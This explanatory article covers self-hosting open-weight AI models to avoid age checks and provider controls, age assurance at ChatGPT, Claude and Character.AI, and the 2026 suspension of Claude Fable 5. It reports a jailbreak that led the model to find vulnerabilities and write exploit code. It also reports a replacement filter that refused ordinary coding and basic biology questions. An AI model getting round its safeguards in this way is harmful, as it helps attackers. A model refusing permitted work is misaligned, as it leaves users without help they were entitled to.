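# Running open-weight AI models yourself to avoid age checks and central control, and the limits of doing so

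## Where the controls on an AI model sit, and which of them a downloaded copy leaves behind

Most people who use an AI chatbot reach it through a company's website or app. The model runs on the company's servers, and the company decides who may open an account, what the model may discuss, how long to keep the conversation and when to retire the model. A person who self-hosts instead downloads a model and runs it on hardware that they own or control. This can avoid age checks, content filters and sudden withdrawals, because most of those controls belong to the company's service and not to the model. Controls that are part of the model itself can remain in the downloaded copy.

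### Weights and the running of a model

A language model is a large network of connections, and its weights are the numbers that set how strong each connection is. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the network, compares the network's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The British civic-technology charity mySociety writes in *Running open LLM models*, "The weights at the end of the process are the trained model". The smaller of two models that OpenAI published in August 2025 has 20.9 billion weights, which take up only 12.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

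Running a model, which engineers call inference, also requires a runtime, a program such as llama.cpp that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The runtime turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the network, gets back a likely next fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process, and they contain no account system, list of users or connection to the developer. Any such feature has to come from other software.

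*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, uses OpenAI's products to distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. People can reach a hosted model only through a company's servers, whether by an app, a website or a programming interface (API) for other software. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the download contains only the model, not the rest of the system.

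### Four degrees of openness

The word "open" covers a range of practices, and companies have used it loosely. On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 group of large advanced economies, meeting in Paris, approved a shared vocabulary, the *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026). It binds nobody. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, spent three months helping to draft it. The ministers set out four tiers, from most open to least, all of them free of charge:

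- Open Source AI with Open Data comes under an open-source licence with its weights, the code to run it, the code that trained it and the full training data.
- Open Source AI comes with the same things, except that a developer may describe the training data instead of releasing them where the law or technical obstacles rule out sharing.
- Open Weights AI comes with the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence.
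- Weights Available AI comes with the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country, by purpose or by whether the use is commercial.

Anyone can download a model from any of these tiers, and in common usage, including that of Bengio and colleagues, all four are open-weight. Training data and training code matter a great deal to researchers studying how a model came about, but they don't affect whether a company can switch off a copy on somebody's laptop. For a person at home, the distinction that matters is the last one, between an open-source licence and a restrictive one. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences. *Run Your Own Model* (2026), an online guide with no named author, notes that Meta withholds rights to Llama's multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from anyone domiciled in the European Union, while DeepSeek,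 a Chinese developer, publishes under the permissive MIT licence, which has no such condition.

### The controls, in the order a message meets them

Users sign in to an account before they can send text to a hosted model. The provider, the company that offers the model, can add an age gate at sign-in, meaning any step that limits all or part of the service by age. It can check other things there too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as its Claude Fable 5.2, but according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. A set of weights on a home disk has no sign-in page where an age gate could be added.

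Next the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. It supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to customers who connect through the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

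On a home machine, the user writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. This gives the user more control than it might seem to, because OpenAI trained its open models to put system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's, when they conflict, and at home one person can write all three.

Filters are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and block or alter any that break the provider's rules. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Filters are not part of the weights, so a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include them. OpenAI tells developers and businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own hosted products. Private users can install a filter too, but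 those who left a service to avoid its filter are unlikely to do so.

Some controls are built into the model itself. OpenAI filtered the training text for its open models for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. In the later stages of training, it taught the models to decline a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. Both steps shaped the weights in the downloaded file. Even offline, a copy therefore tends to decline what its developer taught it to decline, and may not know what its developer kept out of the training text.

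The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, whose hosted version refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status, or answers them with the party line. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this to both training and the choices of whoever deploys the model. The amount of censorship in the weights varies even between models from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model from the same developer, on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger R1's censorship, and V3 censored about 13 per cent of them. Choosing a model to download therefore also means choosing a set of refusals, usually without a list of them. People with the right skills can train refusals away, which is why "remain" in the table below comes with a condition. Outsiders have no good way to tell a trained-in refusal from a filter in a hosted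 model, because they see only the final answer.

A provider can also keep any conversation that passes through its machines. It can monitor for abuse and cut off an account, and the authorities can require it to hand over a user's chat history. Privacy International's *Guide to using an AI chatbot that runs locally* stresses this last risk. Self-hosted conversations leave no log with a provider. If the chat application saves a history, it does so on the user's own disk, where anyone who can unlock the device can read it.

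Last, the provider can change the model or take it away. In June 2026 the United States government instructed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Rose (2026) reported in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*. Such an order works because the model runs on computers that the company controls. Nobody can recall downloaded weights. A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where developers publish models for others to download, can delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions, but determined people will find the model elsewhere. Users of a downloaded model also have to fetch a new version to get a repair, which would reach all users of a hosted model at once. The knowledge in OpenAI's open models stops at June 2024 unless the user connects them to a search tool.

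Supporters and critics of open release almost entirely agree on this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models. They list the controls a developer gives up over each downloaded copy: monitoring, rate limits, detection of unusual activity, revocation, safety updates, investigation of abuse and the ability to discontinue the model. On the day it published weights of its own, OpenAI conceded that if attackers retrained the models, it could neither add protections nor revoke access. The two sides disagree about which models this matters for. Even Toh and Jain would let anyone use small educational models anonymously.

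### The licence, and a table of the controls

A licence also comes with the weights, but it is a legal text and cannot by itself block any use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found an explicit licence on 85 per cent of them, but a reference to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, on only 21 per cent. About 61 per cent had permissive open-source licences. These grant such broad rights that they conflict with a separate list of forbidden uses, and the licence often prevails. The two OpenAI models have this combination, an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy.

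Enforcement of a model's licence is weaker still. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never agreed to and could reach only through a link. It is also unsettled whether copyright, the usual basis of an open-source licence, covers weights. A developer who wanted to sue would first have to learn what someone was doing on a private machine, and Chae and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to do this. A licence can restrain a company with a public product and a legal department, but it has little force against an individual running a model at home.

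| Control | Where it sits | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account, age gate, usage limits | The provider's sign-in system | Vanish |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the provider adds to a conversation | Pass to the user, who writes them or leaves them out |
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs on the provider's servers | Vanish, unless the user installs some |
| Trained-in refusals | The weights | Remain, unless someone retrains the model |
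| Gaps left by filtered training data | The weights | Remain, unless someone retrains the model |
| Logging and monitoring | The provider's servers | The provider's log vanishes; any local record passes to the user |
| Updates | The provider's servers | Pass to the user, who decides whether to fetch a new version |
| Withdrawal | The provider's servers | Vanishes for copies that people already hold |
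| Licence and use policy | A legal text that accompanies the weights | Remain, with little prospect of enforcement against a private user |

### Three arrangements that people confuse

The right-hand column describes a model on the user's own device. People also say "using an open model" to mean one of two other things, which the table fits less well.

mySociety tried two of the arrangements with a single model, the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. The charity ran it on a laptop to summarise survey responses, because some respondents had put personal details in them and the text could not leave its own equipment. For a second job, on material that was already public, it rented a server through Hugging Face at about $0.80 an hour. The weights were the same and the charity still chose the model and wrote the instructions. But the rented server came with an account, an access token tied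 to that account and a bill. A server company has terms of use, can ask who its customers are and can close an account, so a customer who rents has exchanged the AI provider's controls for a landlord's. The landlord's are usually looser about what the model may discuss. They are no looser about payment, and a card payment identifies an adult fairly well.

In the remaining arrangement, another company runs the open-weight model and offers it as a product. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* relays an interview in which the chief executive of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, said the company now relies more on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama. As with any other hosted model, the company can require an account, impose an age gate, add its own filters and keep the chats. The company benefits from the public weights because it did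 not have to train the model, but its users gain no extra freedom unless they download the weights themselves.

Some programs for running models locally can also use remote ones, which makes it harder to tell where a model is running. Jan, the free application that Privacy International recommends for local use, can also connect to OpenAI, Anthropic and other remote companies, and the group warns that doing so removes most of the privacy benefit. According to *Run Your Own Model*, the popular runtime Ollama lists models that run on Ollama's servers and look almost the same in the menu as local ones, except that their names end in "-cloud". Disconnecting from the internet is a simple test, because a model on the device will keep answering.

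### Whom a rule could bind

A law that requires an age check must make someone responsible for carrying it out. For a hosted model, that is normally the provider, which runs everything. Chatbot laws often call the responsible party the operator, but each law defines the term differently. Self-hosting splits the provider's job among different people, some of whom have never dealt with one another.

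The developer trains the model, sets its refusals, picks the licence and decides whether to publish it, but has little control after release. The model hub can ask visitors to identify themselves or take a model down, though this affects only later downloads from that site, and people constantly modify models and upload them again under new names. Makers of runtimes and chat applications could build in an age question or a filter, but anyone can remove it if the code is open source, as Jan's is. A device maker controls the operating system and could have it pass the account holder's age to applications. A server company is involved only when someone rents its machines, and it can then apply controls through the customer's account.

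On a home machine, the user makes most of the decisions that a provider would otherwise make. A legislature can impose a duty on users directly, but enforcing it would require finding out what they do on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone modifies an open-weight model.

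## How ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI check their users' ages

A provider that wants to treat minors differently first has to work out which users are minors. Methods for doing this, known as age assurance, include asking for a date of birth, estimating age from behaviour or a photograph of the face, and checking an identity document. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, distinguishes services that give minors safer default settings from services that exclude them. It observes that minors may have less reason to get round safer defaults, as long as the defaults don't spoil the service for them. ChatGPT uses safer defaults, Claude excludes minors, and Character.AI admits teenagers but has closed its main feature to them.

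### ChatGPT: a prediction, then a selfie or an ID

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans worldwide, with the European Union due to follow some weeks later. A model estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. The model's estimate can override a stated date of birth. OpenAI updates its predictions, so an account that has had the adult version for months can move to the teenage one.

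When OpenAI lacks information or isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the settings for minors. This protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

In January the restrictions covered graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Since August, OpenAI has put the accounts of users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom it estimates to be under 18, into a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents this version largely as a study aid. The teen version can respond to a request for finished homework with guiding questions, and it reminds users to take breaks. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it or imply that it has feelings. Parents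 who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

Adults whom OpenAI has mistaken for teenagers can keep using the teenage version or prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government-issued ID or both. It gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. The check is not available on every account. It is optional for most people, but OpenAI shows some users a separate notice that requires it.

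OpenAI had a commercial reason to separate adults from minors. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to allow erotic content for verified adults. When age prediction began, Reuters described it as preparation for that step, in a report Profit carried as *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026). That same month, OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the board warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it.

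OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In late March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations, according to an AFP report in Inquirer, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). There was still no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests from everyone. An adult who shows Persona a passport therefore only gets back the ordinary ChatGPT.

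### Claude: adults only, with two separate checks

Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18 and to confirm this when they open an account. Anthropic said in December 2025 that classifiers (small AI models that scan the text) flag a conversation for review if the user mentions being under 18, and that it disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

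In April 2026 Anthropic added identity checks, also run by Persona. These establish who a person is, not whether they are 18, although the two kinds of check accept some of the same documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers only loosely. A user may see a prompt when accessing certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or because of other safety and compliance measures. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences.

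A change to Anthropic's privacy policy, published on 8 June 2026 and effective from 8 July, drew much more attention to these checks. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it doesn't affect business customers or developers who use the API. Under the new clause, Anthropic may ask people to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out that the clause doesn't define those circumstances. The data can include the ID document, a photograph or video of the face, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software can match against another picture.

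Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar described the requirement more narrowly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. He said it applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations, and that it gave them a way to appeal instead of losing access. That may accurately describe the practice in June, but the policy's wording allows much more.

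Anthropic has a separate help page for age checks, *Age assurance on Claude*, and a separate contractor for them, Yoti. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic can ask existing users to prove their age if there are signs that they are under 18, and that one way to do so is to submit a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age. Users can lose access to their account in the meantime. In *Help with age verification*, Seamus (2026), a user of a forum for blind and low-vision owners of Apple devices, described an email in which Anthropic said its team had found signs of use by a child and had paused the account. The link for proving otherwise was due to expire after 28 days.

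Claude's mobile app also uses age information from Apple's and Google's app stores. New laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. If the store reports that someone is under 18, the app stops them from signing in or creating an account, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Anthropic can't correct a wrong entry, so the user has to ask Apple or Google to fix it.

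### Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its invented characters by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day. Teenagers could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. The company said it would identify users under 18 by combining its own age model with outside tools, including Persona.

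Outsiders cannot easily judge how well that model works. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of the age gates on popular chatbots, notes that OpenAI and Character.AI have both announced age estimation but have not disclosed further details or said whether it also identifies children under 13.

### What an error rate means in practice

Even a fairly accurate system can wrongly flag many adults. For example, suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 per cent of them held by minors. If its system catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, it will flag 45,000 adults.

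- Of the 100,000 minors, it flags 90,000 and misses 10,000.
- Of the 900,000 adults, it flags 45,000.
- In total it flags 135,000 accounts, and a third of them belong to adults.

The system wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so it still flags many adults. As minors become rarer, adults make up a larger share of the people flagged. If minors held 5 per cent of the accounts, the same system would flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults. If the provider required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, the system would flag fewer adults but miss more minors.

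Real figures are scarce. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, close to the 10 per cent in the invented example. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the same rate across all of them would put 12 million minors in the adult version. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI has been adjusting the system since.

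There seems to be no public figure for how often OpenAI makes the opposite mistake and takes adults for minors, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of flagged accounts belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults who were put in the teenage version soon after the launch, but complaints can't be used to estimate a rate because nobody complains about a correct guess. A misjudged adult on ChatGPT loses access to some content until they verify their age, while on Claude they can lose the account and everything stored in it.

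### Whether a chatbot can tell a child from the conversation

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether chatbots can work out a user's age from the conversation alone, and whether they act on it when the user is a child. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. A script controlled the mouse and keyboard and opened a private browser window for each conversation, without logging in.

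The researchers wrote messages for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and for teenagers and adults. Some of the children's messages stated the user's age, birthday or school year. Others only hinted at the user's age, through a sum from a second-grade maths class or a remark about liking Peppa Pig. The teenagers' and adults' messages contained only hints, such as a question about an exam or a request for help with a salary negotiation. After each message, the script asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. Each conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check that the chatbot was still answering.

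In some experiments the chatbot received a single such message. In others it received the whole series, first the hints and then, for children, the direct statements.

| Imaginary user and type of message | Correct age group, single message | Correct age group, series of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Child under 13, age given directly | 93% | 99% |
| Child under 13, hints only | 19% | 30% |
| Teenager, hints only | 78% | 87% |
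| Adult, hints only | 79% | 99% |

The guesses about children improved with more hints. After the sixth and last hint, 42 per cent of guesses put the child under 13. The figure was 67 per cent for five-year-olds but 7 per cent for eleven-year-olds, whose questions about school science could come from someone older.

The chatbots almost never acted on the ages they had worked out. In 720 experiments with imaginary children, none blocked the user, although all five companies barred under-13s at the time (Google made an exception for accounts supervised by a parent). In two cases the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult. In another, ChatGPT acknowledged a birthday in July 2020, said the user was five, and in its next answer put the age at 16. The paper calls this pattern "willful ignorance", because under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, a company's duties can depend on whether it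 actually knows that a user is under 13.

The firmest result is that the chatbots blocked no one, since it doesn't depend on interpreting their age guesses. The charge of wilful ignorance is weaker, because a language model can't close a session unless the provider has built a way for it to do so, and an odd guess may not be deliberate. The high score for adults may also overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because a chatbot that treats every user as an adult until told otherwise would get every adult right. Meta AI's guesses for the five-year-old stayed above 20 until the user gave an age.

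The study also did not test the age prediction that OpenAI launched in January, which uses weeks or months of an account's behaviour to identify users under 18. The study's conversations had no account and concentrated on children under 13. The 13 per cent of wrong answers about teenagers in the longer conversations measures something different from the Journal's 12 per cent, because the audit counted a refusal to guess as a miss and its teenagers asked unusually revealing questions about exams and school football.

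### Why adults object

For many adults, the privacy problem starts before anyone asks for a document, because OpenAI predicts age by analysing when both adults and teenagers use ChatGPT and what they talk about. Users can write to the company to object. Otherwise, they can stop the predictions by showing Persona their face or an ID, where that check is available. But people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and verifying their identity makes it harder to keep those conversations separate from their legal name.

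OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited the data they hold, to different degrees. OpenAI receives no images from Persona. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems but can open the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page said Persona would delete the data in line with limits Anthropic had set. The current version omits that sentence and gives no time limit comparable to OpenAI's seven days.

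European data protection law treats consent as valid only if a person can refuse without being disadvantaged. The lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by the trade site PPC Land, noted that Anthropic's policy refers to users who "choose" to verify but doesn't specify what happens to those who decline. If someone has to choose between a face scan and losing a paid account, it is hard to see how their consent would be valid.

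The images could also leak, and a person can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a US government-authorised endpoint, though it remains unclear how sensitive they were. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then backed out after its users objected. They objected partly to Peter Thiel, whose venture firm has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, answered that Thiel has no role in the company's operations. That addresses the complaint about Thiel, but the objection to a large store of faces and passports would apply to any contractor.

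Some people can't pass an age check even when they are willing to take one. Seamus, the forum user whose Claude account Anthropic paused in May, has low vision and could not get the face scan to work. Seamus had no ID at the time and regained access only in November, with a new state ID and a good phone camera. This is one person's story, and Anthropic's original suspicion may have been right, since Seamus was living in a school dormitory and did not give an age. But a 40-year-old with the same eyesight and no ID would have faced the same obstacles.

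The closest evidence on how many people leave a service over such objections comes from pornography sites, which started checking ages earlier.

### Why parents and child-safety groups want checks

One argument for age checks is that children often lie about their age online, so a box that says "I am over 18" stops only those who answer truthfully. Many parents want stronger protection. Families of teenagers have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harm and even suicide, and AFP reports that these cases prompted the company to introduce its age checks. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began to question seven chatbot companies about how they protect children. Some legislatures require certain chatbots to check ages.

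Without age assurance, a provider also has to apply the same limits to everyone or leave teenagers with the adult product. The best answer to adults who resent the checks is that telling adults and teenagers apart reliably would let a company relax its rules for adults. OpenAI made that argument for age prediction in January. The argument has been weaker since the company shelved adult mode, because adults now have to put up with the checks and have yet to see much of the benefit.

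Child-safety advocates don't necessarily trust the companies that run age checks. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), they argue that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products are accepted. Their doubts differ from those of the privacy critics, but both groups would benefit if the companies published error rates for minors and adults in a form outsiders could check.

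A teenager whom Anthropic removes from Claude loses its safeguards and may turn to a chatbot with weaker protection. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. When the testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude pointed them to help and stayed on the issue when they tried to change the subject.

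### Why none of this reaches a model at home

All these checks depend on people using a company's service. OpenAI predicts a user's age from their account history. Anthropic's classifiers analyse the text of conversations, and the company can carry out its threat to pause an account because users have to sign in. Persona and Yoti check someone only when a provider sends that person to them. If someone runs OpenAI's open-weight model on a laptop, OpenAI gets no login times or topics to analyse and cannot move that person into a teenage version.

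The ability to guess an age from conversation is a partial exception, because it is part of the language model and so is included in the downloaded weights. A downloaded model will probably understand a user who says that she is nine, and may well simplify its answer. But the hosted chatbots in the audit understood this too, and still continued the conversation. The researchers had to build their own age-gating chatbot on top of Gemini to show what a working gate might look like. On a home computer, somebody would have to install such a layer and keep it switched on. A parent might do this for a child, but few adults would do it for themselves.

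Character.AI relies partly on open-weight models. It can bar teenagers from open-ended chat on its own site, but it can't control who downloads those models' weights elsewhere.

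## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A government order can shut off a hosted model for everyone at once, while an age check blocks one account at a time. In June 2026, the United States Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public, three days after its launch. Anthropic turned the model off for all its customers, including Americans, for nineteen days.

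### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The news site Axios reports in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

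On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

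According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

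The order allowed Americans to keep using the model, but Anthropic suspended their access too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The identity checks it had begun in April covered only some users and accepted driving licences, which don't establish nationality. Even a foreign passport would not have shown whether a user was barred, since the order exempted foreigners with lawful permanent residence in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company would have to check every user's documents beforehand to keep serving Americans under another such order.

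### How serious the fault was

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

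Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer. In its later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

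These findings come from an interested party, but outsiders supported them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that a company cannot call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that a jailbreak of it adds nothing to what is publicly available. Both statements can be true if, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak gave access only to routine work and the dangerous abilities stayed blocked. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account looks right, but on the Friday afternoon officials had to decide within hours whether to accept it from the company selling the model.

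The decision involved little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

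### Businesses that had built on Fable

Many people used Fable through other companies' products, and they lost access too. GitHub (2026), which had added Fable to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day, suspended it across all versions of Copilot on 12 June and left the other Claude models running. Amazon's cloud division revoked every user's access to both models on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. According to The State of AI, running sessions failed with errors, new requests went to a weaker model, and paying corporate customers lost access at the same time as people on free accounts.

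Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company employs developers in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. TechSpot reported that Legion said each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. Legion did not blame Anthropic, which in its view had only obeyed an order backed by penalties.

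The research firm Gartner advised companies to keep their most important AI work from depending on any one model or provider, and to choose their own fallback for each task instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic switch to a lesser Claude model. Companies could follow this advice by using a second hosted model from another provider, without self-hosting.

### The terms on which Fable came back

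On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of trusted organisations. The list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. In the letter, quoted in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic separately promised government testers early access to models that advance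 abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

Fable also came back with a new filter. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of restricted coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions.

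### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Export controls normally apply when somebody sends a controlled item out of the country. They also apply to a "deemed export", when somebody inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to cut off an AI model.

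The difficulty is that Fable's users never receive any part of the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access under export control. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered remote access.

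The government has two possible replies. One is that access may amount to release because it allows distillation, in which a rival copies the technology by asking a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

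The other reply is that an answer may be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing something the export rules cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this is arguable. This argument would justify stopping dangerous answers. To justify stopping all answers to all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute. In his letter, Lutnick also named the models but no particular outputs.

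Anthropic's side seems to have the stronger argument, but no court has ruled on it. Legion dropped its suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The next provider to receive a letter will face the same threat of prosecution and have only a few hours to decide.

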